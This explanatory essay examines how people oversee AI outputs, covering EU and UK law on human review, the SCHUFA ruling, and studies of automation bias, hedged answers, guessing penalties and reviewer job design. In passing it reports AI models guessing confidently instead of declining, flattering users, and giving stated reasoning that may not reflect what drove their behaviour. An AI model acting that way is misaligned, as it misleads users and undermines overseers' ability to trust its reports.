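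A second opinion from a colleague who understood the system would probably have taken minutes, or perhaps an hour of waiting. A trial on a small part of the system could have revealed the problem without relying on anyone's judgement. Either might well have prevented the exposure, but that is less certain than it would be with an invented citation, because the details of the advice are not public. If the mistake was subtle, a colleague might have missed it too.

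### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had no one to check the answer he got from ChatGPT. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

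The patient came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7. He recovered after three weeks of treatment.

The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so its exact contents are unknown. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have read a statement that was true in one context and applied it to another.

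The man who ate sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT was the only person in a position to check its answer. A call to a pharmacist or a poison centre would have taken a few minutes, and anyone he reached would have told him not to eat it. But he would have had to ask specifically about eating it, because a chemist asked only whether bromide can replace chloride might have given the same answer as ChatGPT.

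He might still have ignored the warning, since he, like Fox, had settled on a goal before he consulted ChatGPT. But unlike Fox, he did not want the result he got, so there is good reason to think that a clear warning would have stopped him.

### Why cases give no rate of harm

All of these cases became known because something went wrong. Many other people have relied on an unchecked answer that was right, and nobody writes case reports about them. Even an exact count of failures would not give a failure rate without the total number of uses. Suppose courts had found invented citations in 1,000 filings. That would be 1% of AI-assisted filings if lawyers had used AI in 100,000, but 0.01% if they had used it in 10 million. Charlotin's database counts filings in which courts found invented citations, but not all the filings in which lawyers used AI.

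Many failures also stay hidden. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. Fox's prompt emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has announced that the court released some of this material to the public in March 2026. If nobody had sued, the public would probably never have learned that ChatGPT was involved.

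The errors that come to light are unlikely to be typical. An invented court decision or football match is easy to expose because anyone can look for it and find nothing, but a slightly wrong reading of a contract may never be noticed. Known cases therefore make checking look more effective than it is, since each one is an error that someone managed to catch.

Cases like these make checking look quicker than it would have been, because we now know which claim was false. Looking up one citation takes two minutes, but the lawyer would have had to look up every citation in the brief. For 30 citations, that would take an hour, which is still little to ask before filing in court. Fully verifying a police report with 100 factual claims might take days. The relevant measure is therefore the time needed to check every answer that looked equally trustworthy at the time, and nobody has measured that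 for most of the people in these cases.

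## What the law counts as real human review

The termination notices for the humanities grants carried Michael McDonald's name, although he had no power to stop them. A signature shows that somebody approved a decision, but not whether they considered it or could have changed it. Two EU laws are meant to distinguish reviewers who make decisions from those who only sign them. The AI Act sets out what a reviewer must be able to do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

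### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

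- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not expressly require evidence that overseers resist it. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians with AI training in Qazi's first trial did worse with flawed recommendations than with sound ones.

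*Article 26* of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the overseer. If an employer expects her to review 400 job applications in a morning, the employer may be in breach for failing to support her.

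Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because working with a partner made no difference in Skitka's second experiment.

### When Article 14 applies, and to whom

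No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

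Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The AI Act presumes that a system complies if it follows an official European standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI has appeared, and it covers providers' quality management. Companies therefore have no official standard for effective oversight.

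Most everyday chatbot use falls outside Article 14 because it is not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. The Act's definition of a deployer, which the German engineering association VDE quotes, also excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity", so a tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit is not a deployer. A lawyer who drafts a client's brief with a chatbot is using it professionally, but this is not on the list of high-risk uses.

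Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose chatbot would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promoted them. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts, but on a strict reading, many leading chatbots could be classified as high-risk. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants may also take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

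The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the GDPR, by contrast, human review can change which rules apply.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, the right applies when a decision concerns an individual, results from automated processing alone, and has legal or similarly significant effects. It does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

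Article 22 does not apply if a person makes the decision, so a company that wants to avoid its restrictions has a reason to put a reviewer at the end of the process, even one who does nothing.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

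If the Court had accepted this, OQ could not have got a full explanation from anyone. As the law firm TLT points out, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain how it reached the score, and the bank did not have that information. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling relied on the fact that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

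The Court thus looked at what happened to applicants with poor scores and did not treat the bank's formal final step as decisive. But frequent agreement between the staff's decisions and the scores does not prove that the staff were careless. A bank may be wise to follow a reliable score and still come under the SCHUFA ruling, because Article 22 concerns what determines the outcome.

### A language model's recommendation in place of the score

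Suppose a screening company uses a language model to read job applications and recommend "interview" or "reject", with a paragraph of reasons. An employer sends it 1,000 applications. The model recommends rejecting 800 of them, and the employer's recruitment officer rejects 792 of those.

The officer signed every rejection, but a recommendation to reject led to rejection in 99% of cases. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a numerical score, so applying it to written advice is an inference. But by the same reasoning, the recommendation would probably count as the decision, and the screening company would owe applicants meaningful information about how the model reached it. Forwarding the model's paragraph of reasons might not be enough, because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an AI agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

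The employer might reply that most of the 800 applicants were unqualified and the officer would have rejected them anyway. A second officer could test this by judging the same 800 applications without seeing the recommendations. If she rejected 780, the model probably made little difference. If she rejected 500, nearly 300 people may have missed an interview because of the model, although some of the gap could come from differences between the officers. The judgment does not require such a test, but it would provide better evidence than the 99% figure alone.

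If the employer ran the model itself, there would be no outside company to hold responsible for the recommendation. The dispute would then be about whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

### Regulators on meaningful involvement

European and British regulators addressed what counts as real human review before chatbots became common. Data Protection Report (2019) summarises their advice that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

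Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, published draft guidance on what this means in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

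- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the decisions in between. Designing the system does not count as review either, because it happens before any decision about a particular person. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

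The recruitment officer would fail this test if she read only the model's paragraph. If she also opened each application and was free to disagree, she might pass it while following 99% of the recommendations to reject. The ICO's criteria describe how a review should be done, and a reviewer could meet them and still miss many errors, as trained radiologists did in the mammography experiment.

Reviewing every case is also wasteful if the system is very reliable. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes how British law moved in February 2026 from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An employer can now often automate a decision openly, provided that it tells applicants and lets them contest the result with a person. This may protect applicants better than having an officer click "reject" 800 times, because an applicant who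 objects can supply evidence that the model missed.

The equivalent EU rules may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026.

### Whether the rules protect people or the system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they depend on abilities people do not have, such as reliably telling when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that having a human reviewer still makes an algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt flawed tools they would otherwise have to fix, justify or abandon.

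The experiments with radiologists, physicians and software testers give Green's first claim considerable support. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, add that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether they realistically can.

His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would do without the rules. Requiring a reviewer makes things worse if the agency would otherwise have dropped a flawed system. But if the agency would have used the system without a reviewer, even a reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors is an improvement. The AI Act also sets separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain.

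In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the operator protects the technology by taking the blame, though they may have had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

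The recruitment officer could easily end up in this position. If the model wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the screening company can say that the employer made the final decision, and the employer can blame the officer. The law offers some protection. The AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, the SCHUFA judgment makes the company behind a score answerable for it, and McMahon held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications of the humanities grants. None of this stops an employer from disciplining the officer for an error she had no realistic chance of catching.

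### Evidence a regulator could ask for

Green proposes that governments, instead of simply removing reviewers, require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their planned oversight works. Agencies would then submit both the justification and the evidence for public review. They would have to demonstrate their reviewers' ability rather than assume it. Institutions may be able to improve reviewers' performance, since pay and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third study.

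Many companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines what would be better evidence. A chart or training certificate can show that a company appointed someone, but the company needs a test to find out how many errors that person catches.

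The override rate can be a misleading measure of human review. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 300 of the wrong ones and 190 of the right ones. The override rate is 4.9%, close to the model's 5% error rate, even though the reviewer missed 200 of the 500 errors.

| | Recommendations | Overridden | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
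| Model wrong | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Model right | 9,500 | 190 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 490 | 390 |

Her review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only from 500 to 390. It might still reassure a regulator, because her override rate of 4.9% almost matches the model's error rate of 5%.

A regulator could learn more by asking for results on cases with known answers. The screening company could mix fictional applications into the officer's ordinary work, some with a planted error, such as a recommendation to reject an applicant for lacking a licence that is listed on the applicant's CV. Using more planted errors gives a more precise estimate of the share she catches. If she catches nine out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%, whereas if she catches 45 out of 50, it is unlikely to be below 78%.

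The regulator could also ask for:

- results from the start and end of a shift, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session
- decisions on the same cases by reviewers who did not see the recommendations
- records of how long the officer spent on each application and whether she opened it
- evidence of what happened to reviewers who often disagreed with the system, including any effect on their pay or workload.

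Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities and to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may show what the system recommended without showing whether anyone read the application, so an employer might have to record that separately.

An employer that hires three people a year could not run a meaningful test on its own. The provider could run one with reviewers from many customers, but good results would hardly reassure applicants if the employer they applied to gave its reviewer half as much time as the test allowed.

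## What gets people to check

A test with planted errors can show that a reviewer misses half of a model's mistakes, but not how to help her catch more. Developers can change what the model writes, designers can change the screen where people read it, and employers can change the reviewer's job. Each remedy has a drawback, usually that it takes more time or annoys users.

### Wording that expresses doubt

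A model's answer can include wording that expresses uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such wording in September 2023 with 404 people who answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. One group saw plain answers, another sometimes saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but…", and the third sometimes saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but…". A fourth group had no AI, and nearly all of them searched the internet.

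| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Across all questions, first-person doubt raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt raised it to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People without AI scored 74.2%, so first-person doubt nearly made up for the accuracy lost by using AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, though, people who saw either wording did much worse than those without AI.

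Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. People in the first-person group still reported using their own internet search more often for hedged answers (34%) than for plain ones (23%). Some of the benefit may therefore have come from general suspicion, which helps when half of the answers are wrong but is much less useful with a model that is nearly always right.

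Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's". The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the gap between the first and last phrases is too large to be due to chance.

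An expression of doubt at the start of an answer applies equally to all of it, even though one paragraph may be solid and the next guesswork. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a single uncertainty score, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

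The shaded words made people agree with the AI slightly more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw the diagram checked answers less often than people who saw no uncertainty information. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. No display improved accuracy, which was between 61.7% and 65.7% in every group.

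People seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking the answer, even though its scores came from the same model as the answer. People who saw no scores checked more but were no more accurate, so checking helped little on questions this hard. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of detail from the effect of the estimates' quality.

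Shading improbable words can mark text that isn't wrong, since a model may give a word a low probability just because several synonyms would fit. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes mixed results. Highlighting improbable words more than doubled the accuracy of people using a model to research cars, especially when the model was wrong. Highlighting improbable code did not help programmers, but highlighting code that was likely to need editing did. The model's probabilities were a poor guide to what the programmers would have to fix.

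### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

An unsure model can also decline to answer, but much of its training discourages this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings favours confident guesses. Most tests also reward guessing. OpenAI examined ten widely used ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

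OpenAI's proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, $t$, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

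With a confidence target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (OpenAI's paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline.

The rule would reverse the ranking of the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. Per 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined to answer the rest.

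| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary marking) | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |

With either penalty, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. But the instructions did not mention a penalty, and the models might have declined more often if told about one.

The right confidence target depends on what the answer is for. If a right answer saves a bookkeeper $100 of work and a wrong one costs $10,000, an error does 100 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the target should be 100/101, or about 99%. Someone settling an argument about a film might be happy with 50%. OpenAI considers it impractical to tailor the penalty to every use and suggests openly stating a few fixed targets. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier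 versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers in a similar way.

OpenAI wants the penalties added to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would be outweighed by the others that reward guessing. It has argued for this on theoretical grounds, without a trial. The scheme also assumes that a model can judge how likely it is to be right.

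If models reliably declined questions when their confidence was below a set target, this would protect people who never check. A tenant who gets no answer about her deposit has no wrong answer to accept, and will probably ask somebody else. But users would also lose some right answers. If a model with a 75% target declines ten questions on which it is 70% confident, it withholds about seven right answers to avoid three wrong ones.

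### Developers' rules on reliance

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, the model should not encourage people to rely on it when that is against their real interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can then simply provide it. The constitution also favours balanced perspectives and independent thinking over dependence on Claude.

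In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking resembles the penalty for wrong answers because it places no answer above even a hedged wrong one. OpenAI also instructed models not to flatter users or simply agree with them.

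These rules set out what the developers want, but neither document measures whether users check more as a result. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of a model, one trained with the rules and one without, planting the same errors in the answers of both, and counting how many people catch. Anthropic could also use conversations with newer models to repeat the analysis in which Sharma and colleagues looked for users who deferred to Claude. A fall in such cases would be encouraging, though a change in who uses Claude could also cause it.

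### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a design technique that interrupts a quick decision so that the user has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them.

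Buçinca and colleagues compared three designs with ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the first, people gave their own answer and could change it after seeing the AI's. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
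| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did even better on the same questions. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

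Users who answer first have something to compare with the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that the employer also gets a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. That record would help show whether a recruitment officer who agrees with 99% of a model's rejections has been thinking for herself.

There is also evidence against having people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. A physician who has settled on a wrong diagnosis may defend it against good advice. And a tenant who asks a chatbot because she has no idea what the law says could only guess.

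### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Earlier experiments gave little reason to expect explanations to help. In a study by He and colleagues, people judging loan applicants gave up more of their right answers when the AI explained its advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

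In one experiment, participants saw an AI's answer for which of a maze's four exits was the right one. The AI was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, seeing the drawn route made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it led people to accept fewer wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50. Tracing a route through a small maze takes about as much effort as solving it, while tracing one through a very large maze takes far less. The theory did not predict every result, since Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an improvement in the 25-by-25 mazes.

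Two further experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check. With written directions such as "left, up, right, up", readers have to work out each step on the maze. A drawn route is easier to follow, and the researchers made errors more obvious by ending the route where it hit a wall or changing its colour past that point. The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for right ones, as in Shaw and Nave's experiment with pay and feedback.

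Passi and colleagues summarise work by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that uses a maze to make the same point about language models. If a model's output states only that a path through the maze exists, the user has to solve the maze to verify it. If the output shows the path, she can follow it with her finger. This lowers $c$, the effort of checking, in the rule for when to check.

Most explanations from language models are less helpful for checking an answer than a line drawn through a maze. A lawyer who asks whether a contract allows early termination gains little from three paragraphs of reasoning, because she would have to check each step. With a quotation and its page number, she can open the contract and compare the words in a minute. The loan explanations in the experiment by He and colleagues showed which features influenced the system, but participants still had no easy way to tell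 whether an applicant would repay.

Passi and colleagues describe other explanations that work by exposing errors. In one experiment, people found 50% more mistakes in a model's summaries when shown the model's critiques of them. In another, showing people the case for and against a claim raised their accuracy by about 20% when a one-sided explanation would have been wrong. In a third, background information from outside the model reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%.

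These methods can also backfire. The background information made people more confident even when it was wrong, and people have found explanations convincing despite contradictions and invented facts. An invented fact is harder to spot than a drawn route that crosses a wall, because it looks like any other fact.

### Explanation formats in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues compared formats in a more realistic setting. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

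Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

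The figures for wrong advice do not really support that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making right advice more convincing. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on its ranked lists.

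A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which the advice and its explanation were either right in all formats or wrong in all of them. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes cases in which the model's help made a larger difference. In a separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

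Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, they chose it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so physicians don't consider others. A list might be expected to have the opposite effect, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon.

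GPT-4 working alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. On these 20 cases, the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than they gained by catching incorrect advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept a good model's advice can therefore improve their results, even if it doesn't lead them to check that advice.

### Redesigning the reviewer's job

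Better wording or explanations cannot help a reviewer who has no time to read them. If a recruitment officer must get through 400 applications in four hours, she has 36 seconds for each. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list ways to organise review work so that people can do it well. Many of these ideas come from research on older kinds of automation or from reasoning about what should help, so few have been tested directly with AI agents.

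**Fewer and larger decisions.** An agent could complete a meaningful unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together. Suppose a programmer spends five seconds on each of 200 permission prompts a day, or about 17 minutes in total. In the same time, she could spend more than three minutes on each of five larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than single commands, which at least suggests that they read the plans.

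Mitchell and colleagues would also let the agent take some kinds of action without asking. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are safe, and a mistake in that decision affects every task. Larger batches also delay the discovery of errors, and a reviewer may not be able to absorb changes to forty files at once. Batches need to be small enough to understand, and each irreversible action, such as deleting customer records, needs its own approval first.

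Mitchell and colleagues want employers to act immediately when a reviewer misses a planted error, by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. A regulator might also use planted errors to judge a company.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If a model makes a mistake in one answer out of 500, a reviewer who checks 500 answers a week will see about one mistake a week. Adding ten planted errors raises that to eleven, which gives her practice and a reason to keep looking. Whether this makes her more likely to catch the real mistake would need to be tested. The employer must also remove any planted error she misses before the answer reaches a customer.

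Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance. An employer that introduces them to detect tiredness might later use them to decide whom to dismiss. Reviewers who know their score matters may also learn to recognise the planted errors and stop looking for anything else. The same risks apply to recording how long people spend on each review or how often they ask for more information.

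Reviewers who regularly do the underlying work without AI will probably keep the skill they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring exercises without AI and rotating between assisted and unassisted work.

The colonoscopy studies suggest that not every rotation will work. The Polish doctors already alternated between days with and without AI, and their detection rate without it still fell. AI may not have caused the fall, but alternating did not prevent it. Practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed. For beginners, the experiment by Shen and Tamkin suggests protecting the work of finding and fixing their own mistakes. This slows the job down, and an employer may be tempted to cut it when a deadline approaches.

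**Time and power to refuse.** Mitchell and colleagues, following Sterz and colleagues, say a reviewer must want to do the job well, be able to do it and be rewarded for doing it. They would not give the role to anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and they would remove targets that reward volume. Paying the pharmacist a bonus based on the number of replies she approves would break both rules.

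Breaks and shared shifts would limit fatigue, and a second person could review the most serious decisions. These measures would not have helped Michael McDonald, who saw that ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling humanities grants were wrong but could not stop the cancellations. Reviewers need the authority to refuse, and their employers have to accept the resulting delay. Training is no substitute for that authority, since even physicians who had completed a course on AI did worse when the AI's recommendations were flawed.

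### Rejected right answers, worn-out warnings and annoyance

People who become more suspicious of an AI may reject some of its right answers, which can cancel the benefit of rejecting wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on right suggestions as well as wrong ones. With the meal pictures, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, but by only one point over all questions. Accuracy on the other three-quarters must therefore have fallen by about 5 points, from roughly 72% to 67%.

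If those two effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would gain about 1 point from catching errors and lose nearly 5 from doubting right answers. The estimate is rough, since the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. But it suggests that a 30-second wait before every answer could make users of a very good model less accurate as well as slower.

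Hedging can also make people less accurate when the model's answer is right. In the group that saw impersonally worded hedges, people were right 94.8% of the time when a right answer had no hedge and 83.1% when it had one. Hedges therefore need to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Users also have less reason to ignore a selective warning. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model 1,000 questions and it gets 20 wrong. Each mistake she misses costs her $2,000, and a check costs $20 and catches half of all errors. If a warning appears on every answer, she can't use it to decide which to check, and each check saves her $20 on average, which is what it costs. If the warning appears on only 100 answers, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones, checking one of those 100 saves her $120 on average.

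| Answers | Number | Wrong | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 100 | 12 | $120 | $20 |
| Without a warning | 900 | 8 | $9 | $20 |

She should check every answer that comes with a warning and none of the others. She will still act on the eight wrong answers that came without a warning, but trying to find them would cost her more money than acting on them.

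Even a well-placed warning may lose its effect with repetition. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues each gave people only eight questions, in sessions of just over 20 minutes, so their results don't show how people react after reading "I'm not sure" a thousand times. Anthropic's testers refused less often after 50 permission prompts, which suggests that repetition does weaken warnings. The warning icon in the Penn State experiment made no difference even the first time people saw it.

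People may also dislike features that make them think. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, having the AI express doubt in the first person lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant found the AI too "non-committal" to trust. Buçinca and colleagues found that the people who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Cognitive forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so it may be least helpful to people who are least inclined to check on their own.

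A company that sells a chatbot therefore has a commercial reason to leave such features out or let users turn them off. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent had switched off or reduced its permission prompts before the company changed the default. An employer can require its staff to use such a feature and limit it to decisions where an error would do serious harm. Nobody can require the tenant to use one, and the tenant can switch to another chatbot that sounds more certain.
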